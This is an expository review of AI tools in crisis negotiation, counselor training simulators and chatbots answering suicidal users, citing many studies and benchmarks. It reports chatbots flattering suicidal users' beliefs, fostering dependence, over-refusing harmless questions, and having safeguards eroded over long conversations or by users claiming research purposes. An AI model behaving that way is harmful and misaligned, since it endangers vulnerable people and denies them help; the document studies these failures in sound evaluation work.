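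The closest use studied is in humanitarian work, where negotiators bargain with armed groups and officials for access to people who need aid. In *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2024) built tools on GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that used background material on two real cases to fill in standard planning templates. One template separates what the two sides agree on from what they dispute, another sets out the motives behind their positions, and a third maps the people who might influence the outcome.

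The researchers ran each tool 30 times to check whether its answers were consistent. For one case, they also compared two of the completed templates with versions by experienced negotiators, using cosine similarity, the measure also used by the Dutch retrieval tool. The average scores were 0.93 and 0.92. The software took seconds to fill in templates that could take negotiators a week or more.

Ma and colleagues took these scores as evidence that the summaries were about as accurate as the negotiators' own, but similarity is a poor test of accuracy. "He will release the child" and "He will not release the child" share nearly all their words, and many similarity measures would rate them as close. A model can also make the same mistake 30 times, so consistency does not rule out invented facts. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but similarity would still be a poor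 test of their accuracy.

The researchers also interviewed 13 humanitarian negotiators and showed them a video of one tool at work. Some were already using ChatGPT. The negotiators thought such tools would be mainly useful for digesting long documents and suggesting arguments they might not have thought of. They worried about Western bias, invented facts, relying too heavily on the software and leaks of confidential information. Running a model on an organization's own computers would reduce the risk of leaks.

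These negotiators often have days to prepare, whereas deployments in Norfolk and Suffolk most commonly lasted one hour. A police tool would have to work from a live conversation, perhaps with shouting and a bad phone line.

Case summaries look like the safest first use of software. The second negotiator already keeps notes, and software could list demands, deadlines and names for an officer who is taking over. Each item should link to the recording, because a wrong deadline could get someone killed. A transcript could also help the team notice that a person has stopped mentioning the future, or that the police have given two different answers to the same question.

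Translation software could let a negotiator start talking before an interpreter arrives, but accurate wording may not be enough. Grubb and colleagues describe a study of 25 Dutch and Belgian negotiations in which people from individualist Western cultures used persuasive arguments more often than people from more collectivist cultures, and were quicker to respond to such arguments with a compromise. An argument that persuades a Dutch speaker may therefore have less effect on someone from a more collectivist culture, even if the translation is perfect. An interpreter should take over as soon as possible and check what the software has already told the person.

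Stokoe and Sikveland (2019), in another study that Grubb reviews, examined what happens when the second negotiator prompts the first. Some prompts were advice for the first negotiator, while others were lines to pass on to the person in crisis. The lines to pass on were riskier, and unsuccessful prompts disrupted the conversation. A copilot that drafts complete replies would supply this riskier kind of prompt, whereas a short note such as "he has mentioned his sister twice" would leave the choice of words to the negotiator. In a spoken negotiation, the other person can also hear the pause while the negotiator reads.

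### Where experience from crisis lines stops applying

Most people whom negotiators talk to are in crisis, so some lessons from crisis lines should carry over. Busy negotiators, like busy counselors, are likely to trust a fluent AI suggestion too much. The Indian counselors tended to delete questions from AI drafts, and negotiators may need to do the same, since asking too much too soon may make them sound like interrogators.

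Negotiation differs more from crisis counseling when someone else is in danger. A crisis counselor can concentrate on what helps the texter, but a negotiator must also consider how each sentence might affect a hostage. Standard advice is to keep the conversation on the hostage-taker and away from the hostages. A language model trained on crisis counseling might instead suggest asking how everyone in the room is feeling, which would draw the hostage-taker's attention to the hostages.

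Police negotiators may also use pressure and deception that would be unacceptable on a crisis line. Grubb describes offering a false choice, such as "Do you want to come out now or in five minutes?", and asking several questions that invite a yes before asking for the release of a hostage. A Dutch framework of ten ways to influence people includes intimidation. Yet English negotiators also named honesty as one of their main strategies, and a person who catches the police in a lie has good reason to doubt what they say next. Police should decide in advance which tactics a program may suggest, because a model trained on old transcripts would learn pressure and deception along with the listening skills.

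A program that follows only the conversation will also miss much of what affects it. Suppose Daniel becomes angry because he has seen armed officers on the stairs. The program may attribute his anger to Ruth's last question and suggest an apology. It might also suggest telling him that nobody is coming in, minutes before the commander sends a team through the door. Giving the program the tactical plan would fix that problem, but a draft could then reveal the plan to Daniel.

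Promises need the tightest control. CREST's article defines trust partly as the belief that the negotiator can deliver on promises, but negotiators lack the authority to grant many of the things people ask for. The commander decides whether officers pull back, and a prosecutor decides on charges. If a program drafts "You won't go to jail for this" and the negotiator reads it aloud, the police have made an offer that nobody authorized. The software should withhold any draft containing a commitment until the commander has approved it, even if the negotiator has to keep the person talking in the meantime.

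## Training with simulated callers and suspects

A program that plays a caller or a suspect in training can make mistakes without putting anyone in immediate danger, but trainees can learn bad habits from it and carry them into real conversations. Studies can evaluate a simulator at four levels: whether trainees liked it or felt more confident, whether they performed better in simulation, whether they performed better with real people, and whether those people had better outcomes. Studies of AI simulators have rarely measured the last two.

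### How a simulator works

Ordinary role-play needs a colleague or an actor who is free at the right time, and in a group only a few people get a turn. In a simulator, a language model plays the other person. Most simulators have five parts:

1. A persona, which sets out who the character is and why they are in distress.
2. Hidden facts for the trainee to discover, such as suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, with rules for when the character may reveal them.
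3. A language model that receives the persona, the rules and the conversation so far, and writes the character's next reply.
4. A feedback module, often a second model, that comments on what the trainee wrote.
5. A score.

*Validating GenAI feedback in suicide prevention training* (Haber, Levi-Belz and colleagues, 2026) describes a training simulation built on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, using only written instructions. The trainee chats with Ido, a 29-year-old colleague who has been struggling since a traumatic event. Under the instructions, Ido must not reveal suicidal thoughts before the tenth turn or accept help before the twentieth. Afterwards the model plays Rotem, a psychologist, who comments on the conversation and scores it from 1 to 10.

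Counting turns stops Ido from revealing everything at once, but a trainee can also ask the right question and get an evasive answer because of it. 988's guide recommends asking about suicide within roughly the first five to seven messages, when Ido may still have to hide his thoughts. Rotem praised one trainee for asking directly about suicidal thoughts, but also said this was too direct an opening. A slower start may suit a worried colleague, but a 988 counselor who practiced on Ido could learn to ask too late.

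A better rule would have the character reveal each fact only in response to what the trainee does. A character might admit to a past attempt only if the trainee asks about one, and mention a roommate only if the trainee asks who is nearby. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a trainer for child helplines that combines a language model with a belief-desire-intention model, an explicit account of what a character believes, wants and plans to do. In such a design, the rules can determine whether the child trusts the trainee enough to disclose something, and the language model is needed only to word the reply.

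Hidden facts also let the developers count how many trainees found out about a plan and how many missed it, because they decide in advance how much danger the character is in.

### The Trevor Project's simulator

The Trevor Project, an American nonprofit that runs crisis services for LGBTQ young people, began using a simulator in 2021. According to Google's *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis*, the developers used thousands of transcripts of role-plays between trainers and volunteers. Staff then chatted with the simulator and rated whether its replies were sensible, specific and authentic, and whether the simulator met the learning objective.

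The first character, Riley, is an anxious and depressed teenager in North Carolina. The second, Drew, is in their early 20s and faces harassment and bullying. Trainees complete their first two role-plays with the simulator before moving on to role-plays with staff (The Trevor Project, 2021). The organization trained more than 1,000 counselors this way within the first year.

Two people who had worked on the simulator founded ReflexAI to supply similar ones to other crisis lines. Hepburn reports in *Flight Simulators for Mental Health* that its customers include a 988 center in Oregon, and that the Veterans Crisis Line planned to use its characters to train new staff and refresh the skills of more than 1,200 existing responders. Sam Dorison, ReflexAI's chief executive, told Hepburn that the Trevor Project's trainees became more comfortable asking directly about suicide and were better prepared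 for role-plays with staff. Dorison sells the product and gave no measurements, so his account is weak evidence even that trainees liked the simulator.

### Characters who recover too quickly

Language models tend to play clients who are easier to counsel than those played by people. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) analyzed 64 practice chats in which a student played the client and 74 in which a language model did. Both sets of chats used the same case studies, and a classifier labeled every sentence. The students used 59% of their sentences to explore the problem, compared with 45% for the language models, which disclosed the problem sooner and moved on to solutions.

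The trainees also steered or structured the conversation less with simulated clients, in 12% of their sentences compared with 23% with human clients. Someone who practices only with simulated clients may therefore get little practice at guiding a person who rambles or holds back. The two sets of chats took place on different platforms and with partly different groups of students, which could explain some of the gap. The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, is also old.

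More recent models have a similar weakness. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in two patient simulators and compared the results with conversations in which people had played or described depressed patients. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients' messages were about being stuck in the problem. The simulated patients began to leave that stage around the third turn and soon sounded positive. They also varied less from one another. The simulator's design could matter more than the model's size, so a bigger model may not fix this.

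A language model also played the counselor in the simulated conversations, so its replies could have caused some of the quick recovery. Hoang and colleagues got consistent results with a second counselor model, which makes this explanation less likely. Quick recovery is a serious flaw in training because a trainee whose caller calms down after three messages will probably think the messages worked.

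Developers can instruct a character to resist, but it can then resist more than a real person would. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie and colleagues instructed simulated patients to doubt encouragement and be reluctant to open up. Some trainees thought this was good preparation, but one complained that a patient seemed stuck in a loop of polite refusals, whereas most real people would eventually agree to a suggestion just to end the subject.

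Simulated callers become stereotypes when all those from one group behave alike. If every simulated veteran is gruff, trainees may expect real veterans to be gruff and misread one who jokes. Louie and colleagues cite research in which simple prompts produced caricatures and bias. Crisis lines could reduce this risk by using several different characters from each group and, as Dorison recommends, involving people from that group in writing them.

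### Practice with and without feedback

Louie and colleagues also ran a randomized study of what such practice teaches, with 94 people in the United States and Britain who had less than a year of counseling experience. Each participant chatted with one simulated patient for 10 minutes, practiced with another for 20, and chatted with a third for 10. During the practice, one randomly chosen group could also read AI feedback on each of their replies, including suggestions for better wording.

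Classifiers then measured how often participants used each skill in the first and last chats. The table gives the change in the share of their messages, in percentage points:

| | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | p-value for the difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 0.001 |
| Strong reflections (saying back what the patient expressed) | +1.4 | +3.7 | 0.32 |
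| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 0.30 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.91 |

Only the difference in empathy was statistically significant. The paper emphasizes that the feedback group improved significantly at reflections and questions while the other group did not. But the two groups' gains in these skills did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that feedback caused the improvement.

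The fall in empathy among people who practiced alone has two likely causes. The last patient was less forthcoming about feelings, which gave everyone fewer chances to show empathy. The simulated patients also resisted advice but responded no better when shown empathy, so novices without feedback learned to give less advice but had no reason to keep showing empathy.

The feedback model and the classifiers were trained partly on the same expert annotations, so the study may have partly measured how well participants learned the feedback model's particular standard for empathy. It had no group that practiced with human role-players, so it cannot show whether the simulator is better or worse than ordinary training. The researchers also avoided suicidal scenarios.

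Participants who practiced alone became more confident in their listening skills even though they showed less empathy. Both they and the other participants rated the patients as highly authentic. A crisis line that judged a simulator by trainees' confidence or enthusiasm could easily adopt one that made their skills worse.

### When the feedback is wrong

Some of the feedback in the study was mistaken. It criticized one participant for assuming how a patient felt when the patient had already said so. It discouraged another from asking an open question and then recommended one. A participant with experience of addiction work objected that it kept recommending empathy in a case where the children's safety should have come first. Another, who received corrections on six of seven replies, felt that nothing would ever be good enough. These participants noticed the problems, but a less confident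 novice might have followed the feedback.

Rotem, the simulated psychologist, had the opposite fault of scoring too generously. Haber and colleagues had three trained raters score 54 conversations with Ido. Rotem's scores correlated fairly strongly with the raters' average, at 0.72, but were 1.2 points higher on average. Correlation does not detect this kind of error, because adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. On Rotem's scale, 5 or 6 means inconsistent skills and 7 or 8 means solid ones, so a trainee whom the raters would give a 6 could easily get a 7 and stop practicing too soon.

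Subtracting 1.2 points from every score would correct the average but not the disagreements about individual trainees. A supervisor could use these scores to choose which transcripts to read first, but should not use them to decide who is ready to answer real texters.

Earlier studies of the same simulator found that users felt more confident after using it. In *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026) piloted a similar tool for practicing safety planning, again to test whether it was feasible and acceptable.

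### Whether counselors improve with experience

Counselors also practice by doing the job. In *Adapting from Downturns*, Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026) studied over 1.5 million Crisis Text Line conversations from 2015 to 2020. They compared the first 50 and latest 50 conversations of counselors who had handled at least 125. A language model rated how well each conversation ended on a scale of 1 to 5, with low scores for endings such as when the texter left abruptly. Counselors improved on average, but 36% did not.

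The 36% figure is only a rough guide to how many counselors failed to learn, because scores also vary by chance. If no counselor's skill changed, about half would still look worse. The spread of the scores suggests that a counselor whose skill stayed the same would typically show a difference of about a quarter of a point between two averages of 50 conversations. Some of the 36% therefore probably improved, and some of the other counselors probably did not. The figures also leave out the roughly three-quarters of counselors who never reached 125 conversations, and changes in the service itself could account for part of the average gain.

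Even so, not all of the volunteers improved after hundreds of hours of real conversations. The volunteers had limited supervision and feedback, much like the novices who practiced alone with simulated patients.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the moments at which conversations went wrong. Their model estimated, after every message, the probability that the texter would leave abruptly. For each of the counselor's replies they calculated:

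change in risk = P(leaves abruptly), after the texter's next message − P(leaves abruptly), before the counselor's reply

If the probability rises from 20% to 55%, the change is 35 percentage points. In a conversation that ended badly, the researchers called the reply with the largest rise a "downturn". They then looked at how counselors handled similar moments later in their first 50 conversations, and used this to predict which counselors would eventually improve. The predictions were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

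That is too inaccurate for deciding which counselors get extra supervision, but downturns could help in choosing what to practice. A counselor whose texters often disengage just after saying they want to die could rehearse that moment in a simulator and get comments from a supervisor.

### Simulated suspects

Police had a structured test of negotiation skills long before large language models. In *Development and Validation of a Role-Play Test*, Van Hasselt, Baker and colleagues (2005) developed a role-play test for crisis negotiators and checked whether it could separate experts from non-experts. The non-experts were weaker across the categories of active listening, the skill that the FBI's stairway model is based on.

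A test that could not tell expert negotiators from novices would be useless for measuring training. A test that passes this check does not prove that a trainee who raises their score will negotiate better, because experts also differ from novices in experience and judgment. The check is still a sensible minimum, and developers of AI trainers could apply it by having both groups talk to the same simulated suspect.

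The Adaptive De-escalation Trainer, a 2025 prototype from the University of Texas at Arlington, lets an officer speak aloud to a simulated person in crisis. It detects phrases that experts have marked as helpful or harmful, and adjusts the pitch and speed of the character's voice. Three experienced officers each held one conversation with it and rated it on seven-point scales. Their average rating was 6.67 for logical replies and 5.33 for responsiveness to de-escalation tactics, which was the lowest.

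The pilot hardly tested the voice adjustment, because officers only twice used a helpful phrase just before a reply. Of the character's 24 replies to other remarks, 75% were still positive, which suggests it was too easy to please. Replies took 4.3 seconds on average, a long pause in a tense exchange.

In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated civilians respond faster and less politely. They collected 5,000 online videos, kept 1,500 real encounters between police and civilians, and used most of the transcripts to train small language models that can run on portable equipment. Before training, one model answered an order to step out of a car with "I am afraid I cannot comply with that request." Afterwards, it refused angrily and demanded to know why the officer had stopped the car.

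A police de-escalation instructor and a crisis intervention expert rated replies in 12 scenarios without knowing which model had written them. The best newly trained model averaged 4.28 out of 5, compared with 3.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger general-purpose model, and less than 2.31 for the untrained small models. It replied in 0.38 seconds, while Gemini took 3.5 seconds.

These are large improvements in realism, but the choice of videos could introduce a new bias. People tend to post dramatic encounters, and the researchers kept only those with enough conflict. Officers who practice with the resulting characters could come to expect hostility from everyone. In a further test, a language model played the officer, and Hasan and colleagues rated the models playing suspects more highly if more of their conversations de-escalated. This is a doubtful way to judge a training partner, because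 a suspect who gives in too easily would score well. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether practicing with these models improves officers' decisions or reduces their use of force.

Other developers want to assess body language as well as words. *From Multimodal Signals to Adaptive XR Experiences for De-escalation Training* (Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) describes an early German system that uses extended reality, a category that includes virtual reality headsets. Microphones, cameras and body sensors record how the officer speaks, stands and reacts. The developers eventually want the virtual citizen to respond to all of this. For example, it might step back if an officer speaks loudly, crosses their arms and uses "du", the informal German word for "you".

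The system often misreads people. In speech from 20 police officers, it classified formality correctly 68% of the time. It recognized gestures with 82% to 88% accuracy, but scored only 51% on a measure of recognizing seven facial expressions, and did especially poorly on anger. If such errors made a virtual citizen react badly to a polite officer, the officer would learn nothing useful. The developers have not yet combined the signals to trigger automatic reactions, and they leave the interpretation to human trainers.

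Another project put a 3D hostage-taking scenario on mobile phones. The trainee communicates through the phone, as a negotiator might, and a language model plays the characters. The project focused on feasibility and immersion. These are reasons to try the simulator with negotiators, but they are not evidence that it trains them.

### From simulation to real conversations

Sorted by the four levels, the evidence looks like this:

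| Study or system | What the evidence covers | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Louie and colleagues | 94 novices with simulated patients | Performed better in simulation |
| The Trevor Project | Accounts from the service and a former employee | Liked it |
| Nobile and colleagues | Pilot of feasibility and acceptability | Liked it, at most |
| Adaptive De-escalation Trainer | Ratings by three officers | Liked it |
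| Haber and colleagues | Accuracy of AI scores | None, though earlier studies found more confidence |
| Rudolph and colleagues; Hoang and colleagues; Hasan and colleagues | Realism of the characters | None |
| Nierula and colleagues; mobile phone scenario | Technical feasibility | None |
| Van Hasselt and colleagues | Whether a test separates experts from non-experts | None, as it did not test training |
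| Nguyen and colleagues | Real conversations over time | Better with real people on average, but through experience, not a simulator |

Human-led training has better evidence. In the ASIST trial, monitors scored real calls and found that the training changed outcomes, at least by the end of the call.

A crisis line could test a simulator in much the same way. Suppose counselors ask 77% of callers about suicide, as they did at the Californian Lifeline centers, and training with a simulator might raise this to 85%. A trial would need about 375 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if every conversation were independent. But one counselor's conversations tend to resemble each other. With ten conversations per counselor and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, each group would need about 710 conversations, from 71 counselors.

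A large service could easily do that, since the Trevor Project trained more than 1,000 counselors with its simulator in less than a year. The comparison group should spend the same number of hours in role-plays with staff, because the simulator replaces those role-plays.

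## Chatbots that answer people in crisis directly

When someone in crisis writes to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, nobody checks the reply before the person reads it. Their developers did not design these chatbots as crisis services. The response to a message about suicide therefore depends on how each company has trained its model and what safeguards it has added.

### From a message to a reply

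Suppose that someone types, "I can't see the point of any of this anymore." Companies publish only parts of their designs, but a typical system works roughly like this:

1. The app sends the message to a language model, along with the earlier conversation and the company's standing instructions.
2. The model writes a reply. Its training has steered it toward sympathy, toward suggesting a helpline, and away from giving information about methods.
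3. A separate classifier checks what the person wrote for signs of suicide risk.
4. If the classifier finds enough risk, the app may show a banner with crisis line numbers, block the model's reply, or move the conversation to a model that the company considers safer.

Saltz and Leibowicz compared AI companies' public documents as of February 2026 and found different approaches to users in crisis. Anthropic had a classifier that triggered a crisis banner in Claude. Google's policy was for Gemini to redirect people to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to keep talking, offer grounding exercises and mention hotlines. Meta let outside developers decide whether to switch on its safety classifier. As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew, no company connected suicidal users directly to a human helper.

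*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how risk is detected in Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six researchers work. Ash's classifier first quickly flags any message that might be a sign of risk, then uses a slower language model to recheck the flagged messages and discard false alarms. A confirmed risk triggers a banner and closer monitoring of Ash's replies for up to five turns. The classifier has no access to Ash's replies, so a banner may appear even when Ash is responding sensibly to a mention of something long past.

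Two stages help because the base rate is low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A first stage with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 475 of those 500, along with about 50,000 other messages. If the second stage confirmed 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, about 428 correct flags and 500 false ones would remain. Nearly half of the banners would be justified, compared with about 1% after the first stage alone. However, the second stage would wrongly dismiss about 47 messages that the first had correctly flagged.

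### Hints spread over many messages

People do not always state their risk in one message. They may mention sleeping badly on Monday, giving away a pet on Wednesday and feeling like a burden on Friday. A classifier that scores each message separately can miss the risk.

Suppose that one user in 500 is at risk, and that each of these hints is three times as common among people at risk as among everyone else. If the hints are independent, each one multiplies the odds by three:

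odds after the hints = odds before × 3 × 3 × …

The odds start at 1 to 499. One hint raises them to 3 to 499, a probability of about 0.6%, which is too low to justify an alarm. Five hints raise them to 243 to 499, or about 33%. Combining the evidence would justify flagging this person, but a classifier that scored each message alone would put the probability at about 0.6% each time. Real hints overlap, so the true probability would be lower than 33% but still much higher than 0.6%.

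The language model receives the earlier conversation, but it can become less reliable as the conversation goes on. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, OpenAI found that its safeguards degraded over many turns. A person can also gradually get a model to break its rules, for instance by saying the questions are for research. In November 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media, working with Stanford psychiatrists, reported that four leading chatbots handled explicit statements of crisis better than symptoms that emerged gradually. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, but OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standard for reliability.

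### Agreeing too much, or pulling back

Companies train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. The resulting habit of agreeing too readily is called sycophancy. If a man writes that his family would be better off without him, a sycophantic reply might say that this makes sense after everything they have been through. The reply sounds kind, but it endorses his belief as well as acknowledging his pain. A good counselor would accept that he feels like a burden and then ask whether it is true.

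The effect can build up because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including any earlier reply in which it agreed that the family would be better off. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, tested 12 models on mental health tasks and found that sycophancy was a significant weakness of the general-purpose ones, including GPT-5.1.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 conversations in which testers tried to lead one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, into harmful behavior. Each ran for about 40 exchanges, and 18 of the 20 contained at least one violation. The most common violation was sycophancy during a crisis, which occurred in 15 conversations. The model encouraged emotional dependence in ten. The testers were looking for failures, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

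A chatbot can also fail by disengaging from the person in crisis. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 American mental health professionals and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with the open model OLMo-2-32b. Over seven messages, each client revealed seven risk factors in random order, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The participants rated 829 replies. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking.

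That could feel like rejection to someone who has just disclosed a suicide attempt. Judd and colleagues also cite evidence that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, so a chatbot has little reason to avoid the subject. Every message in the experiment added a risk factor, so the model may have been reacting partly to the length of the conversation. OLMo-2-32b was also roughly comparable to GPT-4o mini, which is now old.

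### What tests found in 2025

Ryan McBain of RAND, a nonprofit research organization, led two widely cited studies in 2025. In the first, language models rated the appropriateness of replies to suicidal people. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reports that the models could be "surprisingly discerning" but rated the replies as more appropriate than expert clinicians did.

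In the second study, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk, and recorded whether each chatbot answered directly. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*, none of the chatbots directly answered any of the riskiest questions. But they did not meaningfully distinguish between intermediate levels of risk, and were not significantly less likely to answer high-risk questions than very low-risk ones.

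Stamatis and colleagues later put the same questions to three newer OpenAI models and to Ash, 100 times each. The table gives the share of direct answers:

| Clinicians' rating of the question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 89–93% | 89–93% | 89–93% | 27% |
| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
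| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 became steadily less likely to answer directly as the risk of the question rose, unlike the chatbots in the original study. GPT-5.1 did worse on this measure, so a newer version is not always safer. It answered directly 14% of the time in the riskiest group, almost entirely because of one question that it answered directly 81% of the time.

Ash rarely answered questions directly, even the most harmless ones, but that does not necessarily make it safer. One medium-risk question comes from someone who is having suicidal thoughts and wants advice, and a direct answer could be what that person needs. The test records only whether a chatbot answers directly, not whether the answer is good. Stamatis and colleagues nevertheless include the average rates of direct answers, 11% for Ash and 54% for GPT-5, in their summary of "enabling or harmful content".

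*Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers from before 2026. Chatbots were generally good at empathy and seldom gave overtly harmful replies unless someone was trying to get around their safeguards. They did not assess risk without prompting, and they performed worst when the risk was moderate or ambiguous. They often took several turns to suggest human help. Without prompting, none suggested putting lethal means out of reach, which is a standard part of a safety plan on a crisis line.

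### DistressBench: 25 models, 718 conversations

*DistressBench* has the most detailed results on recent models. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations in English. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all of the rest. The situations range from loneliness and grief to planning a suicide and the aftermath of an attempt.

Each conversation has its own list of criteria, usually about ten, which a reply either meets or does not. Clinicians gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20:

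score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Suppose that giving the 988 number is worth 18 points, acknowledging the person's pain 12, and saying that the chatbot is not a clinician 5. A reply that does everything except give the number scores 17 out of 35, or 49%. Three language models judge each criterion by majority vote. In a sample of 75 conversations, they agreed with individual clinicians somewhat more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

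The best of the 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.9%, while the three versions of GPT-5.6 scored between 72.7% and 76.4%. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not Meta, had newer flagship models by December 2026, and these may do better.

The models were much better at avoiding mistakes than at giving active help:

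| What the criteria require | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Not moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizing the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation (steps to reduce the distress) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row matters least, because clinicians gave criteria of this kind little weight. A language model had put one in nearly every first draft. The result for de-escalation is more worrying, because a warm reply that does nothing to calm someone may leave them in as much danger as before. The models did hardly any better when the danger was more immediate, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning suicide or self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on the plan.

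Reference replies by clinicians scored 98.7%, which shows that a good reply can meet nearly all of the criteria. Clinicians wrote both the criteria and the reference replies, in most cases by revising a language model's drafts. Unlike the chatbots, they could see the criteria while they worked on the replies, so the score does not measure how well human counselors would do. A counselor answering a live chat without seeing the criteria might score much lower.

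Longer replies also tended to score higher. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and it fell from first place to seventh when Rein and colleagues adjusted for length. That adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes space. But someone in acute distress may not read 747 words, and the scoring doesn't account for this.

It is also unclear how closely the scores reflect good care. Clinicians judged that the replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, while those they would not send met 58.2%. The difference is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed on which replies to send. A lead of a few points on *DistressBench* is therefore weak evidence that one chatbot is better for people in crisis.

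### Recognizing a crisis but missing a step

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about resources, such as naming a particular service. The share was 15.9% for the model with the best overall score and 69.6% for the one with the worst.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete conversations, which made up a third of those where the models recognized the crisis, and found that the models suggested some kind of human help in 94.5% and none in 5.5%. If the sample is representative, the models suggested no human help in about 2% of all the conversations where they fully recognized the crisis. More often, a conversation was incomplete because the advice was too general, or because the model had named a service earlier but left it out of the last reply, the only one that counted.

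The researchers also tested the models without the apps that people normally use. In an app, a banner might have shown the crisis line number that the reply left out.

However, the 35.3% covers only conversations in which the model fully recognized the crisis. Judging by the published counts, the models missed at least one recognition criterion in about a third of all conversations, and a person whose crisis goes unrecognized may be less likely to get suitable help. Some of those misses are debatable, because clinicians disagreed more about recognition than about anything else. They had no common rule on whether a reply had to name the danger or could act on it without naming it.

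Results from another test, VERA-MH, also suggest that chatbots are weak at guiding users to human care. Rein and colleagues cite a study in which none of ten general-purpose models scored above 30 out of 100 on that part of the test.

The models may be capable of these steps even when they leave them out. Rein and colleagues showed models their own replies next to clinicians' replies that met a criterion the models had missed. In cases accounting for 85% of the lost scoring weight, the model had not judged the clinician's reply to be better, but could identify which reply met the criterion when told what it was. Sometimes it gave reasons why leaving out the resource was right. The experiment cannot show whether the models undervalue referrals or the criteria require too many.

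Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final message in 7.5% of attempts, including 34.2% of attempts at conversations labeled as escalating but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that treats every refusal as safe would have counted these empty messages as successes. A filter apparently reacted more to agitation than to danger. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they reached the model, and Anthropic's own app may behave differently.

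Claude Fable 5.1 scored about two points higher overall than the earlier version because it returned far fewer empty messages. On the conversations that both versions answered, it scored about two points lower.

### How far a scripted test can go

In *DistressBench*, the user's next message is the same whatever the chatbot says. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to play the user, so the conversation can change direction. It has 100 characters, 90 of whom have some level of suicide risk, and conversations can last up to 30 turns. A second model judges the chatbot's replies and ignores any banners.

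An adaptive simulated user is more realistic in principle, but the studies of training simulators found that simulated patients often recover too quickly. A chatbot could look better than it is because the simulated user is easy to comfort. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which compared an earlier version of VERA-MH with clinicians' ratings, warns that nobody yet knows whether its results carry over to real users. That version of VERA-MH had no characters under 18.

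*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) is designed to find a chatbot's worst behavior. It had one language model play clients in counseling conversations of up to ten turns. If the counselor model behaved acceptably, the program revised the client's approach and tried again, up to five times. This process produced a clinically significant failure in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases, depending on which of eight models played the counselor.

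Repeated attempts raise such figures. If each attempt had a 40% chance of producing a failure, five independent attempts would produce at least one failure 92% of the time. The failures also included blaming clients and treating normal emotions as disorders, which are harmful but not always dangerous. The study shows that persistent pressure can make all eight models fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

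Scripted tests are good for comparing models on identical conversations, finding particular weaknesses and checking whether an update has made something worse. They cannot measure how often real conversations go wrong, because the test writers decide how common each situation is, and they cannot show whether a person survives.

### Real conversations with a therapy chatbot

Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash from September and December 2025, all from people who had agreed to share their data. A language model searched the conversations for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then reviewed conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's own classifier had missed. They found three mentions of self-harm without suicidal intent where the person received no crisis resources, but no such cases involving suicide risk.

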